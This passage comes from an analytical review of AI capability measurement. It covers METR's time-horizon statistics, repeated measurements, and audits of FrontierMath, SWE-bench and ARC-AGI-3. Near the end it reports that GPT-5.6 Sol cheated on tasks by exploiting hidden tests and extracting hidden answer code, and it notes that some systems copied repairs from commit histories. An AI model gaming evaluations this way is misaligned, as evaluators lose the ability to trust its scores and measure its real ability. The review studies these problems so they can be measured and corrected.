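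In both models, difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost linearly elsewhere. To illustrate the effect on the horizons with invented numbers, suppose each doubling of human time adds 0.1 units of difficulty within that range and 0.6 units outside it.

1. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 takes 3.3 doublings, or 0.33 units of ability. The system's success rate on 3-minute tasks rises from 50% to 58%.
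2. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours also takes 3.3 doublings, but requires 2 units of ability. The success rate on 30-minute tasks rises from 50% to 88%.

On METR's chart, both steps have the same height. The flat region also makes the horizons inside it unstable. With these numbers, an error of 0.2 units in a system's ability changes its horizon by about 26% outside the region and by a factor of four within it. Consistent with this, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ most from METR's for the systems in this range, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

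Their models can't explain why difficulty levels off. The tasks may really be about equally hard for AI systems, but METR may also have happened to choose easy tasks at the upper end of the range, or its baseliners may have been slow on them. A straight line can fit a range from seconds to 30 hours well and still be wrong over four doublings in the middle, so the line that Liu and colleagues fitted in BRIDGE does not rule out the flat region.

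### Agreement between repeated runs

METR's method treats an AI system's repeated runs on a task as independent, but in 83% of the sets of runs, all the runs end the same way, compared with the roughly 60% predicted. Such agreement is rare unless the chance of success is close to 0% or 100%. Eight independent runs all end the same way less than 1% of the time if the chance of success is 50%, and 66% of the time if it is 95%.

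Much of the extra agreement could arise even if no run influences another. Suppose an AI system has a 98% chance of success on one 1-hour task and a 2% chance on another. Its average success rate on 1-hour tasks is 50%, but eight runs on either task will all succeed or all fail about 85% of the time. The runs look dependent only if we predict them from the task's length alone. Nguyen and Fithian therefore assume that runs are independent once both the AI system and the task are known.

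Knowing the task's general difficulty isn't enough, because some systems are unusually good or bad at particular tasks. The item-response model therefore draws a separate success chance for each pair of system and task, from a distribution centred on the predicted value. This gives the runs within a set a correlation ρ, and n runs then carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, eight runs would count as 1.8. Barry had tried a similar model with ρ set at 0.1, which makes eight runs count as 4.7.

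The same agreement makes AI systems more dependable than one would expect from their 50% horizons. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a refit by Merlet Echavarría that finds the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. This four-run horizon is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. It would be about ten times shorter if all tasks of a given length had the same chance of success and the runs were independent, because each run would then need an 84% chance of success (assuming the log-odds fall by 0.5 per doubling of task length). A system that completes a task once will therefore usually complete it again.

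### Abilities that match METR's chart

Nguyen and Fithian's second model also gives each AI system an ability, α, that doesn't depend on the conversion to minutes. They stretched and shifted these abilities to match the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities almost match METR's values (R² = 0.996), and they match them better than the model's own time horizons do.

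Under METR's assumption of a straight line, the logarithm of a system's horizon is its ability in different units. The assumption barely changes the ability estimates, because they depend on results at every task length and the flat region covers only a small part of the scale. Converting the abilities to minutes introduces the error. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR's chart may track AI ability well even where its time horizons are inaccurate.

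This gives the chart's main message some support. The models are fitted without release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. But the match shows only that the order and spacing of the systems hold when the statistical model changes substantially, not that equal steps in ability are equally important. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing time horizons with a plot of difficulty against human time, so readers can see where a longer horizon reflects little change in ability.

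### Exponential growth and its rivals

Analyses can agree on the time horizons so far without settling which growth curve the horizons follow. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimates task difficulties, AI abilities and the growth of ability over time in a single item-response model. Assuming that ability grows in a straight line, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially, Moss finds a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's figure for recent systems.

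Moss then replaced the straight line with a quadratic curve, a power law and an S-shaped curve that levels off. All four, including the straight line, predicted held-out results about equally well. The S-shaped curve almost never reaches a one-month horizon, while the other three reach it on average between November 2027 and September 2028. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human task times as exactly known.

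*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data don't support exponential growth. It fits an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading AI systems, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On this curve, growth began to slow on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve in two ways. The S-curve has three parameters, while the exponential has two. The error is also measured in squared minutes, so the few systems with the longest horizons determine almost all of it. An error of 10 minutes counts the same for a system with a 4-minute horizon as for one with a 2-hour horizon. METR instead fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so errors of equal proportion count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the fit on the same data they used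 to draw the curve.

Later results also count against this curve. This kind of S-curve reaches half its ceiling when its growth begins to slow. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the curve typically misses by only about 5 minutes, so the curve's ceiling can't be much above five hours. METR estimates a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because METR's estimate uses a newer task suite, but the gap is large.

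Ge and colleagues' more general argument still stands. They suggest that exponential growth could consist of several S-curves, with each new technique taking over as the previous one runs out. They fitted one curve for basic language models, which began to slow in November 2024, and another for training in step-by-step reasoning, which they expected to slow from June 2026. If they are right, growth will continue only as long as new techniques arrive. Like Moss, they think data alone can't rule out either exponential growth or a plateau. How long a trend will last depends on its causes, which the data don't show.

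### How far the 80% horizon moves

Moss also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. This claim depends on the difference between two easily confused meanings of "80% success". A system might have an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length, or of completing a task picked at random from all tasks of that length.

Suppose that a third of the tasks of a given length are of average difficulty, a third are as hard as average tasks five times longer, and a third are as easy as average tasks five times shorter. If an AI system's log-odds of success fall by 1 each time task length doubles, and it has an 80% chance on the average tasks, it has a 98% chance on the easy ones and a 28% chance on the hard ones. Its chance on a random task is 69%, because the easy tasks can't raise success above 100% to make up for the hard ones. The tasks would have to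 be about half as long for the chance on a random task to reach 80%. When the chance on the average tasks is 50%, the chance on a random task is also 50%, because the easy tasks raise it as much as the hard ones lower it.

Moss finds a much wider spread of difficulty in METR's data than in this example. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon is 21 minutes on average tasks and 0.8 minutes on random tasks, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. The random-task figure is more useful because people don't know in advance whether a task is unusually hard for AI.

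But a METR researcher replied below Moss's article that METR fits its curve to all the runs at each length, including those on unusually hard tasks, so the hard tasks already pull the curve down. Moss accepted that the article had been wrong to treat METR's figure as one for an average task. A statistician who works with METR reported a similar model that also averages over random tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Moss included tasks whose human time is only an estimate. Errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty and widen the spread.

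Local regression, one of the methods in Barry's note, essentially averages the success rates on tasks of similar length, including hard ones. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, before any correction for noise. Moss's figure for the best AI systems of December 2025, two months earlier, is about 6 minutes. Two months of progress can't plausibly explain a tenfold difference, so Moss's claim that METR is off by an order of magnitude is probably wrong. METR's 80% horizons may even be too short, as most of Barry's alternative curves suggest.

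The assumed curve matters even more at higher success rates. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the logistic and Weibull curves in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). The two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the logistic value. Much useful work requires 99% reliability. To measure performance at that level, METR would need many runs on short tasks, where failures are rare.

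### What the same data can't settle

Refits can't determine whether AI systems become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task. Ord had earlier suggested that the risk of failure is constant for each minute a human would take to do the task, so that a system with a 50% chance of success on one-hour tasks would have a 25% chance on two-hour tasks. After a refit with the Weibull curve, he concluded instead that the risk declines as a task goes on, because every AI system's success rate fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk would imply.

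Zhao shows that the same pattern can arise when the risk is constant within every task. Suppose that at each length, half the tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of success for every hour of length, and half are easy, with a 50% chance for every eight hours. The average success rate is 71% on 1-hour tasks and 25% on 8-hour tasks. Someone who assumed the same constant risk for all tasks would extrapolate from 71% on 1-hour tasks to only 6% on 8-hour tasks. The risk appears to decline because nearly all the 8-hour successes are on easy tasks.

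Repeated runs contain more information. In this example, the chance that two runs on a 1-hour task both succeed is 55%, the same as the chance that a single run succeeds on a 2-hour task. Zhao proves that this equality holds for any mixture of constant risks. If the risk declines within tasks, the task that gives a single run the same chance is at least twice as long as the original, and if the risk rises, at most twice as long. Zhao finds that this matching task is less than twice as long for all five leading systems in METR's first set of results. This suggests that the risk rises within tasks, the opposite of Ord's conclusion. In the newer set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

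Runs that share a technical fault would agree for reasons unrelated to the task and make the risk appear to rise, so Zhao compared runs from different batches. More fundamentally, Zhao's result assumes that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. Researchers can't test this with METR's data, which never include the same task at two lengths. Human time may also be only a loose guide to difficulty, and Zhao notes that this could produce the same pattern as a rising risk. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to lengthen a task and leave everything else unchanged.

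Nguyen and Fithian also make assumptions that lie outside the statistics: that METR's tasks represent real work, that one ability and one difficulty are enough to describe success, and that human times are accurate and mean the same thing for every task. If METR's suite contains too few of the awkward, poorly specified jobs that software engineers do, every curve will be fitted to an unrepresentative set of tasks. Every refit would also count a mistake in the automatic scoring as a real success or failure.

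None of METR's tasks takes people more than 30 hours, so the data can't show how difficulty rises beyond that. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising along the same line for longer tasks. It could level off again, in which case horizons would rise quickly with little gain in ability, or it could rise steeply, in which case horizons would stall even though AI systems were still improving.

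## Repeating the measurement on new tasks and in new fields

Fitting a new curve to the same data can't reveal whether METR chose unrepresentative tasks or timed slow people. That requires new data, which METR has collected several times, first in other fields, then with a partly new suite, and later with much longer tasks. Each repetition tests only the parts of the original study that it changed.

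### Time Horizon 1.1

METR (2026) released a revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, on 29 January. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, changed 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. The new tasks came from HCAST, which had already supplied most of the longer tasks. They had passed METR's quality checks too late for the original study. The tasks that METR removed or changed generally had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to score well without doing the work. For 26 of the changed tasks, METR revised the human completion time. The other 102 original tasks, 45% of the new suite, stayed the same, so Time Horizon 1.1 partly repeats the original study and partly corrects it.

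METR calculated new time horizons for 14 of the 33 AI systems it had measured before. The table gives seven of these horizons in minutes. These values predate the March 2026 correction, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

| AI system | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
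| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Six of the seven new values are inside the old confidence intervals. The exception is the later version of GPT-4, whose old interval ran from 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The older systems went down and the newer ones went up, so the trend became steeper:

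| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because its current set-up would have needed major changes to work with them. It used their old values in both trends, so both start from the same points.

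The doubling time since 2023 is about a fifth shorter on the new suite than on the original, which means horizons grew 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. Much of the change came from the bottom of the scale. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original suite and 6.5 times on the new one. Four fifths of that difference comes from GPT-4's lower value on the new suite, and the rest from Claude Opus 4.5's higher value. (Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the two ends contribute equally.) GPT-4's horizon lies between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time. A slightly lower success rate can therefore shorten the horizon a great deal, which may explain some of the apparent extra speed since 2023.

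The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the original interval. But as METR points out, that interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and these two suites share many tasks. Assuming the errors in the logarithms of both doubling times are normally distributed, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the errors were independent, but only about 4% of the time if the shared tasks gave them a correlation of 0.5. METR had no strict rule for selecting the new tasks, so it thinks they probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would mean that the two suites measure slightly different things.

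METR had also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own program, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect, it ran five systems on the original tasks with both programs. The horizon of o3 fell from 94 minutes with Vivaria to 78 with Inspect, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, so the choice of program affects some systems' scores. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly, which suggests that a horizon can change by a third just from running the same tasks again.

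On the new suite, the two programs gave nearly equal results for the three systems METR compared, including 116 and 119 minutes for o3. The change of program therefore explains little of the revision, as METR concludes.

Time Horizon 1.1 also narrowed the reported intervals for strong systems. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. METR achieved this by increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number of these with measured human times fell from six to five. METR's intervals treat each task's length as exact, so they leave out the error in the estimated lengths used for most of the new long tasks.

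The improvement didn't last long. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, but Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether this apparent acceleration was real. He quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated and calls for still longer tasks.

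### Week-long tasks

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

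That is a doubling time of about 110 days, nearly the same as the original suite's figure for the period since 2024 and longer than the 89 days from Time Horizon 1.1. Horizons would grow about tenfold a year if they doubled every 110 days and 17-fold if they doubled every 89. The March 2026 correction explains only a small part of the gap. Reducing the latest horizon by 20% removes a third of a doubling from the six or seven since early 2024, which would lengthen the 89 days to about 94. The rest could come from the choice of tasks, the systems released in 2026 or a different starting date.

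The new level also allows a rough test of the earlier trends. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra followed a little over nine months later. Extending each trend from the first system to the second gives:

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 48 hours |
| 109 days | 32 hours |
| 131 days | 24 hours |
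| 196 days | 14 hours |

A working week of 40 hours fits the two fastest trends best. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from just under 3 hours to just over 12. If we start from the upper end, even the slowest trend gives 33 hours, which is hard to distinguish from "about a week". We would expect the new result if fast growth continued through 2026, but it doesn't firmly rule out the slower rates.

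### Tasks that require judgement

The original suite and Time Horizon 1.1 share a limitation that adding tasks of the same kind can't reveal. Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a program can score every METR task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have severe penalties for mistakes. Developers can use automatic scoring to train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Systems might therefore improve faster on METR's tasks than on work that is hard to check.

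METR's November update included more open-ended tasks related to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, based on an article in MIT Technology Review. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results didn't surprise him.

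These results show that the week-long horizon doesn't extend to every kind of research work. They are weaker evidence about the rate of progress. When every system fails a task, the results contain no trend, and the next system might also fail or might suddenly succeed. How to interpret the first result also depends on how often METR's staff would find human-designed tests useful under the same conditions. If they would reject nine out of ten human designs, a moderately capable AI system could easily produce none that they accept.

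### The same method in other fields

In a July 2025 study, METR applied the time-horizon method outside its software tasks and found that horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, but differed in length. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon of several hours in software therefore gives little idea of the horizon in another field.

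Growth rates need care as well, because a doubling of the horizon can represent different amounts of progress. On METR's logistic curve,

doublings per year = (yearly gain in the log-odds of success) / b

where b is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. Suppose that AI systems in two fields gain 2 units of log-odds a year, so that a task with a 50% success rate has an 88% success rate a year later. If b is 1 in the first field, the horizon doubles every six months. If b is 0.5 in the second, it doubles every three months, although success on any given task is improving equally fast.

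In the extreme case, the time a task takes people hardly affects whether AI succeeds. METR found something close to this for video understanding, where the link was weak. For example, a hypothetical system might answer 60% of questions correctly when they take people one minute, and an improved version might answer 65%.

| Fall in log-odds per doubling of human time | Horizon at 60% | Horizon at 65% |
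|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| 0.1 | 17 minutes | 73 minutes |

The same small improvement lengthens the horizon by about a quarter in the first row and more than fourfold in the second. An error of five percentage points in the success rate would have the same effect. When the link is this weak, neither the level nor the growth rate of the horizon is useful, and a simple success rate would be more informative.

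Researchers who apply the method to a new field must also decide what counts as one task. METR requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that people can't easily divide into independent parts, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Suppose an office worker needs 20 minutes to check an invoice, and an AI system checks 95% of invoices correctly. Under METR's rule, the system has a 95% success rate on 20-minute tasks. If a researcher instead counted 100 invoices as one 33-hour task, the system would complete it without error only 0.6% of the time. The two choices would give very different horizons for the same work.

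Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, not all of which use the time-horizon method. These measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, fields that developers have focused on and where answers are easy to check automatically. Progress on WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark, didn't accelerate in the same way. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on this kind of test, but the analysis has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The acceleration may be real but limited to work with checkable answers.

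### How independent the repetitions are

Repeating a measurement can reveal an error only if the new measurement doesn't share the source of that error. The table compares METR's repetitions with BRIDGE, which Liu and colleagues used to estimate time horizons from AI results on several benchmarks.

| Measurement | Team | Tasks | Human times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.1 | METR | 73 new, 53 changed, 102 unchanged | Same method as before, 29% estimated | Doubling in 131 days since 2023; difficulty nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes |
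| November 2026 update | METR | Much longer tasks added | Include estimates | Doubling in 3.6 months |
| Study of other fields | METR | Outside the original suite | Vary by field | Exponential growth at different levels; weak link for video |
| BRIDGE | Liu and colleagues | METR's tasks and four other collections | METR's times, extended with a fitted line | Doubling in about six months; human time explains 81% of the variation in difficulty |

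None of the four combines a new team with new tasks and newly timed people. Time Horizon 1.1 is a good check on whether a few faulty tasks distorted the original results, but its timings used the same approach, so it is a poor check on whether METR's baseliners were too slow. Witkin's complaint that METR relied on a small sample of its peers applies to both suites. BRIDGE relies on METR's timings, so it shares any bias in them.

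The ECI doesn't use human completion times, so its close relation to METR's horizons makes it unlikely that the rise in horizons is just a product of METR's timings. But both scales draw heavily on tasks that a program can score, so their agreement can't show whether progress is equally fast on other kinds of tasks.

A fairly small study could test the timings directly. A second team could recruit professionals through different channels and time them on 30 of METR's one-hour tasks. If individual times typically differ from a task's average by a factor of two, three successful timings per task from each group would measure the ratio of the groups' speeds to within about 11%. A consistent difference of 25% would then be about two standard errors. If the new baseliners succeeded in 57% of attempts, as METR's did, the study would need about 160 hours of work. At METR's rates, that would cost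 $8,000 to $16,000 before bonuses. The study would not test the choice of tasks, and its result might not hold for long tasks.

### Obstacles to repeating the measurement

Longer tasks are far more expensive to time. If the baseliners' success rate continued to fall along METR's fitted curve, about 15% of attempts at a 40-hour task would succeed. Three successful timings would then take about 21 attempts and 830 hours, and cost $41,000 to $83,000 for one task. Thirty such tasks would cost between $1.2 million and $2.5 million. The best AI systems now need to be measured on long tasks, where researchers have the most reason to estimate the times instead.

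An outside team also needs access to the tasks, some of which METR keeps private. METR tests open models on these only through providers that don't retain the data. These precautions help keep the tasks out of training data, but other researchers can't repeat those runs without METR's cooperation.

Running the AI systems is cheaper than timing people, but it isn't routine. METR first tries each system on a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the system's ability. The main runs should take about a day, but in practice an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because programs break, tasks need repairs and human reviewers have to check suspicious successes. Another team could reasonably choose a different scaffold or judge some of those successes differently, and would then get a different horizon from the same system and tasks.

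AI systems can also become unavailable. METR left some older ones out of Time Horizon 1.1 because the public could no longer use them. It used Vivaria to measure an early version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew them. If METR's value for a withdrawn system is wrong, later researchers can correct the analysis but can't collect new runs. Developers could prevent this by keeping old models available to evaluators.

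New systems, by contrast, are missing because METR has limited capacity. In August 2026, its tracker still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable systems. A trend through the best systems on the list could therefore miss some advances or date them too late.

### Repeating a growth rate and repeating a level

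The repeated measurements support rapid exponential growth more strongly than any particular horizon length. Between METR's first two suites, individual horizon estimates changed by as much as 57%, while doubling times changed by about 20% or less. Horizon lengths differ even more outside METR's tasks. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks.

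The measured growth rate depends more on the period chosen than on the task suite. On Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time is 196 days if the trend starts in 2019 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. A later study can therefore appear to confirm or contradict METR's growth rate just by starting in a different year. The required success rate can also matter, at least over short periods. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% success, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as those of older systems. Over longer periods, METR finds very similar trends at both success rates.

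*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests why growth rates are easier to reproduce than horizons. When the reanalysis included the uncertainty in METR's human times, doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. Horizons rose by 28% to 47% when it counted people's failed attempts, and would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if all the human times were wrong by as much as individual people typically differ.

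The reanalysis couldn't test for one possible bias in the growth rate. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the true horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

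## Audits of tasks, scoring rules and test set-ups

If an answer key contains a mistake, or a scoring program accepts unfinished work, the resulting horizon or ability score will be wrong however good the statistics are. Auditors have to read the tasks, the tests and the AI systems' attempts to find such errors.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

The problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath typically take a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid and promised a full human review before releasing new scores.

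The corrected version followed on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) were corrected or removed, more than the first flags had suggested. Epoch AI did not state in these announcements how many people checked each problem. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of AI systems stayed similar.

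A wrong answer key can produce this pattern. Suppose correct answers were marked wrong on all 19 of the faulty problems among the 50 in Tier 4. A system that can solve 80% of Tier 4 problems would then score 50%, and one that can solve 20% would score 12%. The systems would still be ranked correctly, but the gap between them would shrink from 2.8 to 1.9 units of log-odds, because the stronger system would lose 1.4 units and the weaker one only 0.6.

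It is harder to say how much of the rise in any one system's score came from the correction. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on a consultancy's website, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the difference to the corrected problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75% for the new version. The old score corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems (two of the 50 are public). If Epoch AI removed none of those 17, and GPT-5.5 gained credit for all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%. If it gained credit for nine of the 12, which is closer to its success rate on the new version, it would score 63%. Some of the rise therefore probably came from different settings or chance.

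### Unfair and lax tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified has 500 software repair tasks, and a repair counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from the original project. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the AI systems or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

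OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description doesn't mention, so a working repair that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

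The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, which are the most likely to have unfair tests. The problems o3 always solved could have tests so lax that a wrong repair passes, a flaw this audit would have missed. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no system could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so unfair tests could explain much of why scores rose more slowly near 80%.

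However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Scores were therefore lowered by unfair tests and raised by knowledge of the original projects.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and later audited that too. On its 731 public tasks, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, explains that an automatic filter first examined the instructions, tests and AI attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed:

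- AI agents investigated each task several times with access to the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark).
- Five software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the count excludes any faults the filter missed.

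The faults in SWE-bench Pro both raise and lower scores. The best system scored 80.3%, which means it passed 587 tasks. The agents judged only 531 tasks sound and the engineers only 482, so the system must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Lax tests probably don't account for all of these passes, because the agents named them as the main fault in only 4.1% of all tasks (about 30) and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69). In the other cases, the system may have guessed an unstated requirement or known the original repair. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI systems, had already dropped the benchmark because some systems copied repairs from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

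Some errors raise scores and others lower them, so adding a fixed number of points cannot correct an old score. The errors can also change the ranking, because systems differ in how much of the original projects they have memorized. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when the tasks are sound, evaluators have to decide what counts as a success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating in its runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and rescore them if necessary. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the decision about what to count as a success made more difference than any choice of curve.

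METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the system exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

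| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is possible because there are so few long tasks. For example, suppose a system succeeds in 95% of its runs on 1-hour tasks. It makes 30 runs on 16-hour tasks, of which 12 are honest successes, 6 are honest failures and 12 involve cheating.

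1. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate at 16 hours is 40%. The line through the two log-odds reaches zero at 11 hours.
2. Without the cheating runs, the rate is 12 out of 18, or 67%. The line is flatter and reaches zero at 38 hours.
3. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is about 190 hours.

In the first case, the horizon lies between the two task lengths. In the other two cases, it lies beyond the longest task, where it depends entirely on the assumed curve. A slightly flatter curve reaches 50% at a much longer task length.

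Each scoring rule can misrepresent a system's ability. A system that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting the run as a success gives credit for finding a flaw in the test. Leaving the run out assumes that the system would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. In this case, leaving the runs out also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

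METR therefore considers none of the three horizons a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of the task instructions and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a system cheats, so another team could record a different rate with the same tasks. METR still concluded from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems. That is a reasonable way to judge risk, but if one of the three horizons is chosen because it best fits the trend, it cannot also be used as evidence for the trend.

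### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The scaffold can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which players must work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize calls these scaffolds harnesses.

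The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the system chooses to write, whereas the Provider Adapter harness keeps the system's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses OpenAI's software to condense the history when it becomes too long.

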